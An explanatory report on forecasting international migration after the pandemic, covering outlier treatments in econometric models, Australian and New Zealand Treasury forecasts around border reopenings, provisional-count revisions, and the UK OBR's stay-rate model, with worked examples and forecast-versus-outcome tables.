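| 11 richer western and northern countries | 4.4% | 42.7% | 68% | 39% |
| France, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain | 5.9% | 24.6% | 72% | 0% |
| Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia, Slovenia | 10.9% | 8.0% | 50% | 47% |
| 6 eastern countries losing migrants | 5.2% | 72.4% | 65% | 33% |

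Immigration forecasts were mostly within a few per cent of the actual values. Net migration forecasts had much larger percentage errors in three of the four groups, partly because net migration is a small difference between two large flows. In the five countries of the second row, none of the 40 quarterly values fell inside the range. Those 40 values come from only ten yearly figures, so they are weaker evidence than 40 independent values would be.

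In the 2025 version, the ranges for immigration and emigration were also mostly too narrow. They captured the fewest outcomes for Luxembourg, Slovenia, Spain, Portugal, Estonia and Lithuania. Barker and Bijak attribute the poor results mainly to small size or to recent changes in migration patterns. The model may have contributed, since it has no constant to represent each country's usual level, and its priors restrict the variance of the shocks to stop long forecasts from exploding. Neither version reports how accurate simply repeating the last yearly figure would have been, which could have been hard to beat in two calm years.

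Barker and Bijak chose 2018 and 2019 as the test years to exclude the pandemic. The data in the 2025 version end in 2019, and its forecasts up to 2025 include no correction for COVID-19. Barker and Bijak left out conditional forecasts because of computing limits and because the economic series were volatile during the pandemic.

The 2021 version tried to correct for the pandemic by taking outside forecasts of GDP as given and setting the size of the common labour market to zero for the first three quarters of 2020, because borders were mostly closed. This is a large extrapolation, because before 2020 that variable had changed mainly when countries joined or gained access. The model therefore estimates the effect of closing every border from the effect of opening a few more. The correction also treats borders as closed from January, although most of the closures began in March.

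### Five treatments of an extreme observation

Economists who forecast output and employment met the same problem in spring 2020. Most of their solutions fit into one equation:

y_t = c + B₁ y_{t−1} + … + B_p y_{t−p} + d_t + s_t ε_t

In a normal period the one-off shift d_t is zero and the multiplier s_t is one. A forecaster who treats the pandemic observations as ordinary data leaves both at those values. Dropping an observation from the estimation gives it no weight, which is equivalent to making s_t infinite. A dummy variable, which equals 1 in the pandemic period and 0 otherwise, lets d_t take whatever value fits. The forecaster can also estimate a finite s_t, which allows temporarily larger errors. Heavy-tailed errors, usually from Student's t distribution, make extreme shocks more likely in every period, so the forecaster does not have to specify which dates are unusual.

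Suppose a country recorded 94,000, 102,000, 98,000, 106,000, 94,000, 100,000, 108,000, 96,000 and 102,000 arrivals from 2011 to 2019, and 30,000 in 2020. The simplest model has arrivals varying independently around a fixed level. With n observations, mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the 80 per cent range for the next year is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is about 1.4 for samples of this size. The first nine values have a mean of 100,000 and a standard deviation of 5,000.

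| Treatment of 2020 | Level | Typical error | 80% range for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as ordinary data | 93,000 | 22,600 | 60,000–126,000 |
| Drop | 100,000 | 5,000 | 93,000–107,000 |
| Dummy, set to 0 in 2021 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 93,000–107,000 |
| Errors 14 times normal in 2020, normal in 2021 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 93,000–107,000 |
| Errors 14 times normal in 2020, 7.5 times in 2021 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 48,000–152,000 |
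| Heavy tails (t distribution, 3 degrees of freedom) | 100,000 | 5,500 | 90,000–109,000 |

Keeping the observation lowers the estimated level by 7,000 and makes the typical error more than four times as large. Dropping it gives the same results as using a dummy for it, because the dummy absorbs the whole shortfall of 70,000 and none of it affects the level or the spread. Bijak and colleagues warn that dummies can suppress uncertainty in this way. The forecaster must also choose the dummy's value for 2021, and setting it to 1 instead of 0 moves the range to between 20,000 and 40,000.

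With a multiplier of 14, the fall of 70,000 is the size of a typical pandemic-year error, and 2020 gets 1/14², or 1/196, of the weight of an ordinary year. The estimated level therefore hardly changes, but the forecast range for 2021 depends on how quickly the forecaster expects errors to return to normal. The last two multipliers in the table differ only in that assumption.

With heavy tails, the 80 per cent range is only slightly wider than it is after dropping 2020. The 95 per cent range widens more, from 88,000–112,000 to 82,000–117,000. Even so, the model gives a second year at or below 30,000 a probability of roughly 1 in 2,000, because it assumes that shocks are independent from year to year.

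### Why dropping can work for estimation but not for forecasting

Lenza and Primiceri (2020) developed the method of larger errors in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*. They used monthly US data on unemployment, employment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. In April 2020 unemployment rose by 10 percentage points, about a hundred times its typical monthly change.

They gave March, April and May 2020 their own multipliers, shared by all the variables, and let the multiplier shrink afterwards. For j months after May it is

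s = 1 + (s_May − 1) ρ^j

If the multipliers are known, dividing each month's data by its multiplier leaves an ordinary VAR with errors of constant size. Lenza and Primiceri estimated the multipliers together with the other parameters and found values of about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May. April therefore received about 1/4,900 of the weight of a normal month.

When they treated the three months as ordinary data, the model's estimated responses to a rise in unemployment became explosive. Dropping the months gave almost the same responses as the full method, as expected, since the full method gives those months weights close to zero. They therefore accept dropping the months when estimating parameters.

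A forecast also depends on how large future shocks are assumed to be. Dropping the pandemic months means assuming normal-sized shocks from June 2020 onwards. Lenza and Primiceri instead used a multiplier for shock size, with a prior centred on its excess over the normal value of 1 shrinking by 20 per cent a month (ρ = 0.8). A multiplier of 20 in May 2020 would then still be about 6 in November 2020 and 2.3 in May 2021. This made their forecast ranges for consumption much wider.

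The case against dropping the pandemic observations is reasonable, but in May 2020 no data yet showed how fast the shocks would fade, so the extra width of the forecast intervals after May came from the prior. The 2020 working paper concludes that dropping the observations "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), says only that it may underestimate uncertainty.

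Schorfheide and Song's *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2021) is more favourable to dropping the pandemic observations. They excluded the crisis months from the estimation and otherwise left their model unchanged. Its forecasts were poor in the second quarter of 2020 but then matched the median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters. That comparison supports the central forecasts but does not show that the ranges were wide enough.

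Dummy variables give similar estimates with less work. Cascaldi-Garcia (2022), in *Pandemic Priors*, gave each month from March to August 2020 its own dummy in a US model starting in 1975. Those six months are about 1 per cent of the sample, but adding the dummies changed the forecasts made in March 2022. The model with dummies predicted that unemployment would fall for about eight months before rising, whereas the model without them predicted that it would start rising almost at once.

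Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, compared heavy tails with a lasting increase in the size of shocks. The US data favoured heavy tails, which treat the pandemic as a rare event. No robust method clearly forecast best for all variables and horizons.

Hartwig also found that the pandemic can affect a model through its prior. Many Bayesian models use the past variability of each series to set how tightly the prior constrains the coefficients. If that calculation includes 2020, the prior changes even when the forecaster gives the year little weight elsewhere. This should matter more for migration, where priors have more influence. Hartwig recommends measuring variability by the median absolute deviation, which is 1.48 times the median distance from the median. In the ten-year example, this gives 5,900 with or without 2020, whereas including 2020 raises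 the standard deviation from 5,000 to 22,600.

### The observation as a starting point

In the fixed-level example, the 2020 observation affects the forecast only through the estimates. Most forecasting models also start from the latest value, so an outlier there can distort the forecast even if it was excluded from the estimation, as Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*.

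Suppose the forecaster drops 2020 from the estimation but starts the forecast from the 30,000 recorded that year. If 80 per cent of a deviation from the mean of 100,000 persists into the next year, the central forecast for 2021 is 100,000 − 0.8 × 70,000 = 44,000. A random walk gives 30,000. If the shocks are measured only from the yearly changes up to 2019, the random walk's 80 per cent range is 18,000 to 42,000, which does not overlap the fixed-level model's range of 93,000 to 107,000. Here the choice between a stationary model and a random walk matters more than the choice between dropping the observation and using a dummy, and ten observations are too few to determine which model is right.

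Carriero and colleagues tested a way round this by treating the extreme values as missing and letting the model estimate what they would have been. In their US data this usually gave the narrowest forecast ranges, but it fitted the pandemic period much worse than models that allow occasional outliers in the size of shocks.

### How far the methods transfer to migration

Lenza and Primiceri could drop three months out of 378. A forecaster who drops 2020 to 2023 from yearly migration data covering 2004 to 2023 loses a fifth of the record, including any information about how migration recovers from a border closure. Keeping those years untreated is no better, because the model would link a fall in GDP to a collapse in migration and might predict another collapse in the next ordinary recession, even with borders open.

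A shared multiplier is also harder to defend for European migration. It is a fair approximation when all the main US series move sharply in the same month. In 2020, however, arrivals collapsed in Spain but held up in Finland, so a single multiplier would be too small for Spain or too large for Finland. Each country could have its own, but with yearly data each multiplier would be estimated from a single migration figure.

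Larger errors are also symmetrical, so the range of 48,000 to 152,000 in the example allows for a second bad year only by giving the same probability to an equally large boom. A forecaster who thinks the border may stay shut needs a distribution that gives more probability to a fall than to a rise. Separate dummies for each country and year can produce such a distribution, provided the forecaster chooses the dummies' future values and assigns probabilities to them.

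It is sensible to give 2020 little or no weight when estimating how migration and the economy normally relate, and the US evidence offers little reason to prefer one way of doing so. The forecast range for the following years needs a separate judgement about borders and recovery, which none of these methods can derive from the old data.

### A temporary outlier or a new level

With ten annual observations ending in 2020, a dummy for one unusual year and a dummy for a permanent fall are the same column of nine zeros followed by a one. The two models therefore give identical estimates and fit the data equally well, but one predicts about 100,000 arrivals in 2021 and the other about 30,000. Larger error variances and heavier tails do not show which model is right, because only observations after 2020 can distinguish the two cases.

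If the two cases are given equal probability, the 80 per cent range for 2021 runs from about 24,000 to 105,000, with almost no probability in the middle. The average of 65,000 would be a poor planning figure because it is unlikely in either case. It would be more useful for the forecaster to give a separate forecast for each case and state how probable each case is.

An actual figure of 101,000 for 2021 would all but rule out the new level, and one of 33,000 would all but rule out an immediate return. If the figure were 65,000, the forecaster would have to wait for 2022 to see whether it was a halfway point in a recovery or a new level of its own. Norway's arrivals had recovered by 2021, while Spain's were still well below their 2019 level. In Britain, free movement with the EU ended at the start of 2021, so later figures mix recovery from the pandemic with the effect of the new rules.

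## Australia and New Zealand: forecasting a reopening

Australia closed its international border in March 2020. It reopened to residents in late 2021 and to overseas visitors in early 2022, according to *New population projections for Australia and the States and Territories* (2022), a working paper from a research centre on population ageing. New Zealand restricted entry in the same month as Australia and did not reopen fully until 1 August 2022, according to Figure.NZ's *Net international migration in New Zealand*. Officials preparing each government's budget had to guess the reopening date, often more than a year ahead, even though the government itself could choose it.

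In July 2020 the Australian Treasury assumed that the border would open in January 2021, with two weeks' quarantine for arrivals (SBS, *Treasury is assuming Australia's borders will reopen in January*). By October it expected migrants to return from mid-2021, and by May 2021 it had moved the date to mid-2022 (Love, *Budget Review 2021–22*, a briefing for the Australian Parliament). The first two dates were too early and the third was a few months too late.

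New Zealand's Treasury revised its reopening assumption less. In September 2020 it assumed limited travel from mid-2021 and a full reopening on 1 January 2022, according to Research Professional News' *New Zealand's latest fiscal update is pessimistic about the recovery* (2020). RNZ (2020) reported that the finance minister, Grant Robertson, told reporters the date was the Treasury's assumption and not government policy. The Treasury kept the same date in December, according to the Hugo Group's *HVxtra HYEFU Special* (2020), but the border fully reopened seven months later than assumed.

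### Australia's Budget forecasts

The Centre for Population, a unit of the Australian Treasury, forecasts net migration for each federal Budget, using years that run from July to June. The forecasts of October 2020 and May 2021 come from Love. Those of March 2022, May 2023, May 2024 and March 2025 come from the Australian Government's *Appendix A*, an annex on the Budget's population assumptions. The October 2022 figures come from van Onselen's *Australian immigration rockets to new heights* (2023), and the May 2026 figure comes from a fact-check by the news agency AAP, *Taylor compares past figures with future forecast for misleading migration claim* (2026).

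| Net migration, thousands | 2020–21 | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of October 2020 | −72 | −22 | 96 | 201 | | |
| May 2021 | −97 | −77 | 96 | 201 | 235 | |
| March 2022 | | 41 | 180 | 213 | 235 | 235 |
| October 2022 | | | 235 | 235 | 235 | 235 |
| May 2023 | | | 400 | 315 | 260 | 260 |
| May 2024 | | | | 395 | 260 | 255 |
| March 2025 | | | | | 335 | 260 |
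| May 2026 | | | | | | 295 |
| Outcome | −90 | 184 | 538 | 429 | 306 | 292 (year to March 2026) |

The outcomes for the first two years are first estimates. Those for the next three come from the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) releases *Annual net overseas migration falls for the second year in a row* (2025) and *Overseas Migration* (2025). The ABS will complete its 2025–26 figures on 17 December 2026, according to its *National, state and territory population, March 2026* (2026).

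All five forecasts for 2022–23 were too low. Even in May 2023, with less than two months of the financial year left, the Treasury's forecast was 138,000 too low. Repeating the 2018–19 figure of 241,000 for each of the three years from 2022–23 would have given an average error of 183,000, compared with 215,000 for the Budget of March 2022. The later errors were smaller and went in both directions, with the March 2025 forecast 29,000 too high.

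The forecast of 260,000 for 2024–25 was also a target. The government announced in May 2024 that it would cut net migration to that level (Sinar Daily, *Australian population growth falls to three-year low*, 2025). This makes the forecast harder to judge, because it may partly describe what ministers hoped their policies would achieve.

### How much the reopening date mattered

Between October 2020 and May 2021, the Treasury pushed back the date it expected migrants to return by a year. It lowered its migration forecast for 2021–22 by 56,000 but left those for 2022–23 and 2023–24 unchanged to the nearest hundred. If the forecast recovery had depended on that date, the delay should have lowered the later figures too.

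By March 2022 the border was open, so the Treasury no longer had to guess the reopening date. Comparing that month's forecast with the one from May 2021 gives a rough idea of how much error the wrong date had caused. The May 2021 forecast for 2022–23 was 442,000 too low. By March 2022 the Treasury had raised it by 84,000, which left an error of 358,000 that had nothing to do with the date. The revision also reflects ten months of other news, so the wrong date probably accounts for no more than a fifth of the original error.

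The date mattered more for 2021–22. The May 2021 forecast for that year was 261,000 too low. By March 2022 the Treasury had raised its forecast by 118,000, but it was still 143,000 too low, a large error with only three months of the year left.

### Missing departures

In a country with many temporary migrants, most of the people who leave arrived a few years earlier as students or on working visas. Closing the border stops these arrivals and so reduces departures later. Love reports that only about 2,000 international students entered Australia between April 2020 and March 2021. Because fewer students and working travellers came in 2020, there were fewer to go home in 2022 and 2023.

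Let A_t be arrivals in year t, and suppose that a fifth of each year's arrivals leave after one year, a fifth after two and a fifth after three. The other two-fifths settle. Departures are then

D_t = 0.2 (A_{t−1} + A_{t−2} + A_{t−3})

With 500,000 arrivals a year, departures are 300,000 and net migration is 200,000, close to Australia's figures before the pandemic. Suppose the border closes completely for two years and arrivals then return to 500,000 a year.

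| Year | Arrivals | Departures | Net migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Closed, first year | 0 | 300,000 | −300,000 |
| Closed, second year | 0 | 200,000 | −200,000 |
| Open, first year | 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Open, second year | 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Open, third year | 500,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Open, fourth year | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |

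Net migration doubles for two years although nobody is catching up on a delayed move. The country still ends up with 400,000 fewer people than it would have had, because two-fifths of the million missing arrivals would have settled. (British forecasters build on the same relation when they predict departures from stay rates.)

According to figures the ABS published in December 2025, Australia had 3 per cent more arrivals in 2024–25 than in 2018–19 but 15 per cent fewer departures. These percentages imply about 551,000 arrivals and 309,000 departures in 2018–19, which provide a baseline for later years. The figures for 2023 are calculated from the totals and percentage changes that Sinar Daily took from the ABS.

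| Thousands | Arrivals | Departures | Net migration | Above 2018–19 because of arrivals | Above 2018–19 because of departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 551 | 309 | 242 | | |
| Calendar year 2023 | 739 | 208 | 531 | 188 | 101 |
| 2023–24 | 661 | 232 | 429 | 110 | 77 |
| 2024–25 | 568 | 263 | 306 | 17 | 46 |

Unusually low departures account for about a third of the excess in 2023 and almost three-quarters in 2024–25. The October 2022 Budget forecast 235,000 a year, which was close to the 2018–19 level, so its errors split in roughly the same way. The Treasury's tables give only the net figure, so this assumes that it expected both arrivals and departures to return to normal.

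The closure alone probably doesn't explain why departures were still so low in 2024–25. By then the large groups that arrived after the reopening should have started to leave. In 2018–19 departures were 56 per cent of arrivals. If that share of each year's arrivals left evenly over the following three years, nearly 300,000 people would have left in 2024–25, even with a very low figure for arrivals in 2021–22. The ABS counted 263,000. The three-year timing is only a guess, but longer stays would explain the gap. Abul Rizvi, a former deputy secretary of Australia's immigration department, told AAP that governments had routinely assumed too many departures, largely because migrants applied for new visas once in the country.

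### New Zealand's provisional counts

In New Zealand, forecasters also had to work from figures that could change substantially after publication. Stats NZ, the national statistics office, classifies people by their actual movements rather than their stated intentions. Under its 12/16-month rule, a newcomer counts as a migrant after spending at least 12 of the 16 months after arrival in New Zealand. The same rule applies to residents who leave, based on their time abroad. *Measuring NZs external migration* (Dunstan, 2019) explains that final figures therefore take 17 months.

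Stats NZ fills the gap with a model, trained on past border crossings, that predicts which recent travellers will turn out to be migrants. The agency publishes the first estimate within a month or two and revises it every month until the 16 months have passed. The table compares first estimates from Stats NZ's *International Migration* releases for February 2023, 2024 and 2025 with the estimates for the same periods in the releases a year later.

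| Year ending | First estimate of net migration | Estimate one year later | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 52,000 (±2,000) | 57,100 (±300) | +5,100 |
| February 2024 | 130,900 (±2,200) | 113,700 (±200) | −17,200 |
| February 2025 | 32,900 (±1,700) | 17,700 (±300) | −15,200 |

All three revisions were larger than the stated margin, and the last two were about eight and nine times its size. The margins left out most of the risk that travellers would behave differently from those in the training data.

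Small errors in classifying travellers become large ones in net migration. For the year to March 2025, Stats NZ's *Net Migration Eases To Under 30,000* put arrivals at 149,600 and departures at 123,300. A year later, *Net Migration Gain Of 24,200* lowered the arrivals estimate by 10 per cent and the departures estimate by 2 per cent, which cut estimated net migration for the same period from 26,400 to 14,000. Australia also uses a 12-in-16-months rule, but its net migration was much larger relative to arrivals. The ABS revised its net migration estimates from 528,000 to 538,000 for 2022–23 and from 446,000 to 429,000 for 2023–24, changes of 2 and 4 per cent.

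The border closure may have made New Zealand's migration model less accurate. Until mid-2024, Stats NZ trained the model on the 36 most recent months with final figures, according to *Adjusting The Training Window For The International Migration Model* (2024). For the February 2024 estimate, that window would have run from roughly November 2019 to October 2022, and the border was restricted for about 28 of those months. The NZ Herald reported that from April 2020 to March 2022 New Zealand had a net gain of its own citizens and a net loss of foreigners, the reverse of its normal pattern. A model trained on that period could easily be wrong about travellers in 2023, though this doesn't explain why the first estimate for February 2023 was too low and the next one too high.

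In August 2024 Stats NZ shortened the window to 32 final months and added completed records from the four months after them, which it expected to make revisions smaller. The February 2025 estimate came after this change and was still almost twice the later figure.

### What the revisions did to New Zealand's forecasts

In May 2023 the New Zealand Treasury stopped forecasting a recession and lowered its expected peak in unemployment from 5.5 to 5.3 per cent. Infometrics' *Economic and fiscal update* (2023) links both changes to higher migration. In September the Treasury called the migration surge the main driver of growth, according to the NZ Herald (2023).

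That month the Treasury also forecast that annual net migration would peak close to 100,000 in the September quarter, Newshub (2023) reported. The latest estimate it could have used was 86,800, for the year to June, from Stats NZ's *Annual Net Migration Gain Of 86,800*. Stats NZ now puts the peak at 135,500, in the year to October 2023. Most of these people had already crossed the border when the Treasury made its forecast, so it was mainly trying to predict how Stats NZ would eventually classify them.

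When migration fell, the first estimates were too high, which made the fall look slower than it was. Economists at Kiwibank, a New Zealand bank, had expected net migration to settle at around 30,000 a year. In *Mammoth migration is more than a Covid catch-up* (2024), they stopped treating the surge as a temporary catch-up and raised their forecast to between 40,000 and 50,000. Less than a year later, annual net migration was 14,000. In the year to September 2026 it was 22,611, according to interest.co.nz's *Net loss of NZ citizens topped 64k in September year*. The original forecast was closer to both figures than the revised one.

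The shortfall in departures seems to have mattered less in New Zealand than in Australia. New Zealand's net migration fell by about 110,000 between the peak and the year to February 2026, mostly because arrivals fell by almost 99,000. Departures rose by only about 12,000.

### Was the rebound predictable?

By 2021 forecasters knew how few temporary migrants had entered Australia, so they could have predicted that departures would be low for several years after the border opened. There was also an early sign from New Zealand that departures could fall quickly. Net migration there reached 91,700 in the year to March 2020, a record at the time, and *Record migration sets scene for Budget 2023 pressure* (Patterson, 2023) attributes the spike to border closures and lenient visa rules that kept migrants in the country.

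Yet published forecasts pointed to a slow recovery. In April 2022 the Centre for Population's *2022-23 Budget* (2022) predicted that population growth would climb to 1.4 per cent by 2024–25, and that migration lost in the pandemic would leave the population smaller than previously forecast. Growth reached 2.5 per cent in the year to September 2023. By June 2024, five years of net migration had added about 1.26 million people, some 50,000 more than five years at the 2018–19 rate. (A gap remained compared with the 2019 Budget, which had assumed faster migration.)

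Critics' forecasts were no more accurate. In InDaily's *What the budget tells us about the future of migration* (2022), a demographer asked whether the Budget's high migration assumptions were realistic. Early in the closure, Rizvi had correctly raised the possibility of negative net migration in 2020–21, but he thought the long-run level was unlikely to be much above 175,000 (Pearls and Irritations, *Australia can't rely on overseas migration anymore Mr. Treasurer*).

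Rizvi later argued, in *Treasury's net migration forecasts and the 'big Australia' furore?* (Pearls and Irritations, 2023), that the Treasury's forecast of 400,000 for 2022–23 was probably too high. He relied on a quicker ABS series of permanent and long-term movements, which stood at 316,730 after 11 months. That series had exceeded net migration in every year from 2004–05 to 2020–21. The relation had reversed in 2021–22, but he expected it to return to normal. Net migration turned out to be 538,000, so a relation that had held for 17 years was a poor guide in the second year after a border closure.

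Policy also added to the surge, in ways that calculations based on cohorts could not capture. Rizvi blames a booming job market and pandemic-era rules, including unlimited working hours for students, and gives little weight to people catching up on postponed moves. The timing partly supports him, because the increase began before the government changed in May 2022 and so did not depend on the new ministers' policies. But students had also been unable to enter for almost two years, and annual totals don't separate those who came for the work rights from those who had been waiting to come.

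His argument about the timing is stronger. He writes that the boom was already clear by October or November 2022, yet the Treasury kept its forecast of 235,000 until the following May. A forecaster who had predicted Australia's departures exactly, but expected arrivals only to return to their 2018–19 level, would have forecast net migration of about 340,000 for 2023. That would have been about 190,000 too low, but much closer than any Budget forecast before May 2023.

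## The United Kingdom: forecasting departures from past arrivals

Australia's net migration overshot after its border reopened partly because few people had arrived during the closure, so few were due to leave. The reverse happened in Britain, where about 1.4 million people arrived in each of 2022 and 2023, and many of them, especially students, have since left.

| Period | Net migration |
|---|---|
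| 2012–2019, yearly average | about 240,000 |
| 2020 | about 93,000 |
| 2022 | 891,000 |
| 2024 | 331,000 |
| 2025 | 171,000 |
| Year to June 2026, provisional | 77,000 |

The last figure comes from the ONS's *Long-term international migration, provisional* (26 November 2026), and the 2020 figure from Ferguson's *UK net migration set to fall to lowest level since 1997* (2026). The others are ONS estimates quoted by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the official forecasts of the British economy and public finances. The OBR needs a migration forecast because migrants add to the workforce and to tax revenue. Net migration accounted for about two-thirds of adult population growth in its March 2026 forecast, according to the OBR's *Forecasting net migration*.

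High departures help explain why net migration is now so low. Xinhua's *Britain's net migration falls to lowest level since 1997, excluding pandemic period* (2026) reports that 738,000 people arrived and 661,000 left in the year to June 2026. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute, puts the averages for 2012 to 2019 at about 750,000 arrivals and 500,000 departures. Arrivals are therefore back near their old average, but departures are about 160,000 above theirs.

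### What broke the series

The pandemic produced the low figure for 2020. At the start of 2021, before travel had recovered, Britain also ended free movement with the EU and began to require visas from EU citizens. Over the next year or so the government opened or widened routes for Hong Kong residents, Ukrainians, care workers and foreign graduates of British universities. It began to tighten the rules in 2023, first by stopping most students from bringing family members, and in July 2025 it closed the care route. People from outside the EU made up about a third of arrivals between 2012 and 2020, but about three-quarters in 2025. (Asylum seekers, including those who cross the Channel in small boats, have recently been 5 to 15 per cent of arrivals from outside the EU.)

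The ONS changed its method of counting during the same period. Until 2020 it relied on the International Passenger Survey. It now uses visa and border data for arrivals, and tax, benefit and student records to help work out who has left. These administrative records cover far more people than the survey did, but they don't show emigration directly. Someone who disappears from the tax records may have moved abroad or stopped working. As in New Zealand, confirming a long absence takes at least a year.

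The ONS recalculated its estimates back to 2012 to fit the new method, but this worked mainly for foreigners. For British citizens, the figures before and after 2021 still come from different methods, and the IFS attributes most of the apparent rise in British emigration to the change in method. Some of the 160,000 extra departures may therefore not reflect a real increase in the number of people leaving.

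Even the level of net migration before the pandemic is in doubt. The IFS cites a 2023 estimate by Aristotelous, Smith and Bijak of 430,000 for 2019, with a 50 per cent range of 350,000 to 530,000. The ONS figure for that year is 183,000.

A forecaster therefore has 14 annual figures, from 2012 to 2025, which is too few for an ARIMA model by the OECD's rule of thumb. The figures also span a pandemic, a new visa system and a change in how British citizens are counted. The OBR avoids these problems by not extrapolating net migration.

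### The stay-rate model

The OBR forecasts arrivals and estimates departures based on who has already arrived. It sorts migrants with visas into a few groups, such as workers, students and dependants, and forecasts each group's arrivals from recent visa applications and grants. It then adjusts for visa holders who will not stay long enough to count as long-term migrants, and for announced changes in the rules. If the government has announced no changes, the OBR assumes that arrivals will stay roughly the same in number and composition.

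It then applies stay rates. Let A_{k,t} be arrivals on visa type k in year t, and S_{k,a} the share of a group still in the country a years after arrival, with S_{k,0} = 1. Departures of visa holders are

D_t = Σ_k Σ_a A_{k,t−a} × (S_{k,a−1} − S_{k,a})

The sum runs over every visa type and every year since arrival. The bracket is the share of the original group that leaves between year a − 1 and year a. If 80 per cent of a group are still there after two years and 70 per cent after three, 10 per cent of the original number leave in the third year. Net migration is then

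N_t = Σ_k A_{k,t} − D_t + B_t + E_t

where B_t is the net migration of British citizens and E_t that of EU citizens who settled before the rules changed. Neither group needs a visa, so the OBR has to make separate assumptions about them.

Net migration can swing widely even when everyone behaves as before. Suppose 300,000 people arrive every year except one, when 600,000 arrive, and half of each year's arrivals leave after two years.

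| Year | Arrivals | Departures | Net migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 2 | 600,000 | 150,000 | 450,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 4 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |

In year 4 arrivals are normal, but net migration is zero because half of the large group leaves. A random-walk forecast based on year 2's net migration of 450,000 would be 450,000 too high for year 4. Treating year 4's zero as a new level would give a forecast 150,000 too low for year 5. The stay-rate equation predicts every departure correctly, because everyone who leaves in year 4 was already in the country by the end of year 2.

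The OBR says its model is most accurate in the near term because next year's departures come mostly from groups whose size is roughly known. Departures five years ahead come increasingly from people whose arrival must also be forecast.

### Where judgement enters

The stay rates differ widely by visa type. These are the OBR's assumptions for its March 2026 forecast.

| Visa type | Share that has left after six years |
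|---|---|
| Study | nearly 50% |
| Work | about 30% |
| Family and dependants | about 15% |
| Humanitarian, including asylum | about 10% |

If 100,000 extra students arrived, nearly 50,000 would leave within six years, compared with 10,000 of 100,000 extra refugees. The 2022 surge included both groups and many dependants, so a forecaster who knew only its total size could not have predicted how many people would later leave.

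The OBR estimates these rates from the Home Office's Migrant Journey data, which record each migrant's visa status at the end of every year since arrival. These data show whether someone still has permission to stay, but not whether they are still in the country. A worker who goes home two years before their visa expires is still counted as staying, while someone who overstays is counted as having left.

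The records go back to 2004, but workers and students who came under the system introduced in 2021 have been less likely to leave than earlier groups. The OBR therefore gives recent groups more weight when it estimates stay rates for the first five years after arrival. It has no data on them beyond that, because the system was only five years old when the OBR made its March 2026 forecast. For later years, it uses judgement to raise the stay rates of earlier groups, assuming that recent groups will continue to be less likely to leave. This is plausible, but longer visas may only have delayed departures by a few years.

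Small differences in these rates matter because the groups are so large. For the 1.4 million people who arrived in 2022, a stay rate ten percentage points too high would remove 140,000 departures from the forecast. Those departures would be spread over several years, but their total is almost twice the latest net migration figure.

The assumptions about people without visas look weaker. In March 2026 the OBR assumed that the net outflow of British citizens would return to about 85,000 a year, the average for 2012 to 2024. That average mixes two methods of counting, and if the newer method is right, the earlier years make the average too low. The ONS now puts the net outflow at 137,000 and calls it broadly stable. For EU citizens, the OBR assumed that the net outflow would shrink to zero by 2028, because few new people can join a group defined by arrival under the old rules. That outflow was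 still 45,000 in the year to June 2026.

The three members of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee then decide on the published figure, which may differ from the model's. For the last year of the five-year forecast, they have usually adopted the long-run level in the ONS population projections, which the ONS normally updates every two years. The IFS finds that the final-year figure matched the ONS level in seven of the eight forecasts up to March 2026. The model has therefore mainly influenced the first few years of the forecast.

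### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares the OBR's last three forecasts with the provisional outcome. The single-year figures for November and March come from Newswav's *Spring statement 2026* (2026), the averages from the broadcaster LBC, and the October figures from the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). The October average is the March average minus the 70,000 a year by which the OBR said it had cut its forecast. The other two final-year figures come from the IFS account of how the OBR follows the ONS projections.

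| OBR forecast | Year to June 2026 | Average, 2026–2030 | Final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 262,000 | 295,000 | 340,000 |
| March 2026 | 200,000 | 235,000 | 290,000 |
| October 2026 | 120,000 | about 165,000 | 230,000 |
| Provisional outcome | 77,000 | | |

Newswav describes its two figures only as forecasts for "2026". Each year in the IFS chart of OBR forecasts ends in June, so Newswav's figures probably cover the same twelve months as the outcome. If so, the three forecasts were too high by 185,000, 123,000 and 43,000.

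Repeating the previous year's figure, which the ONS now puts at 204,000, would have given an error of 127,000, clearly smaller than the November forecast's and about the same as the March forecast's. The October forecast beat this benchmark, but the OBR published it on 28 October, almost four months after the period had ended. By then the OBR had visa data up to June and was estimating a figure that the ONS had not yet released.

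Some outside forecasters expected a steeper fall. In February 2026, Oxford Economics' *Lower immigration will hit UK growth and raise borrowing* predicted that net migration would fall below 100,000 that year. The IFS reports that James Bowes of the University of Warwick suggested it could turn negative. Both seem to have meant the calendar year, for which no estimate exists yet, but the latest figures support their predictions more than the OBR's March forecast.

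Official projections have been less accurate over longer horizons. The IFS finds that net migration between 2015 and 2025 was on average 170,000 a year higher than the ONS had projected five years earlier. Through the 2010s the ONS kept projecting a fall towards older, lower averages, and it did not foresee the surge. It then projected too much net migration after the surge, which it expected to fade slowly. Its January 2024 projections had net migration falling in a straight line from about 670,000 in the year to mid-2023 to 315,000 in 2027–28.

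The OBR rejected that straight line in its March 2024 forecast. It expected a sharper fall because the extra students would soon begin to leave and new visa rules would reduce arrivals. The fall was sharper, and the stay-rate method improved on the ONS path, but every OBR forecast from November 2023 to March 2025 was still more than 100,000 too high for 2025.

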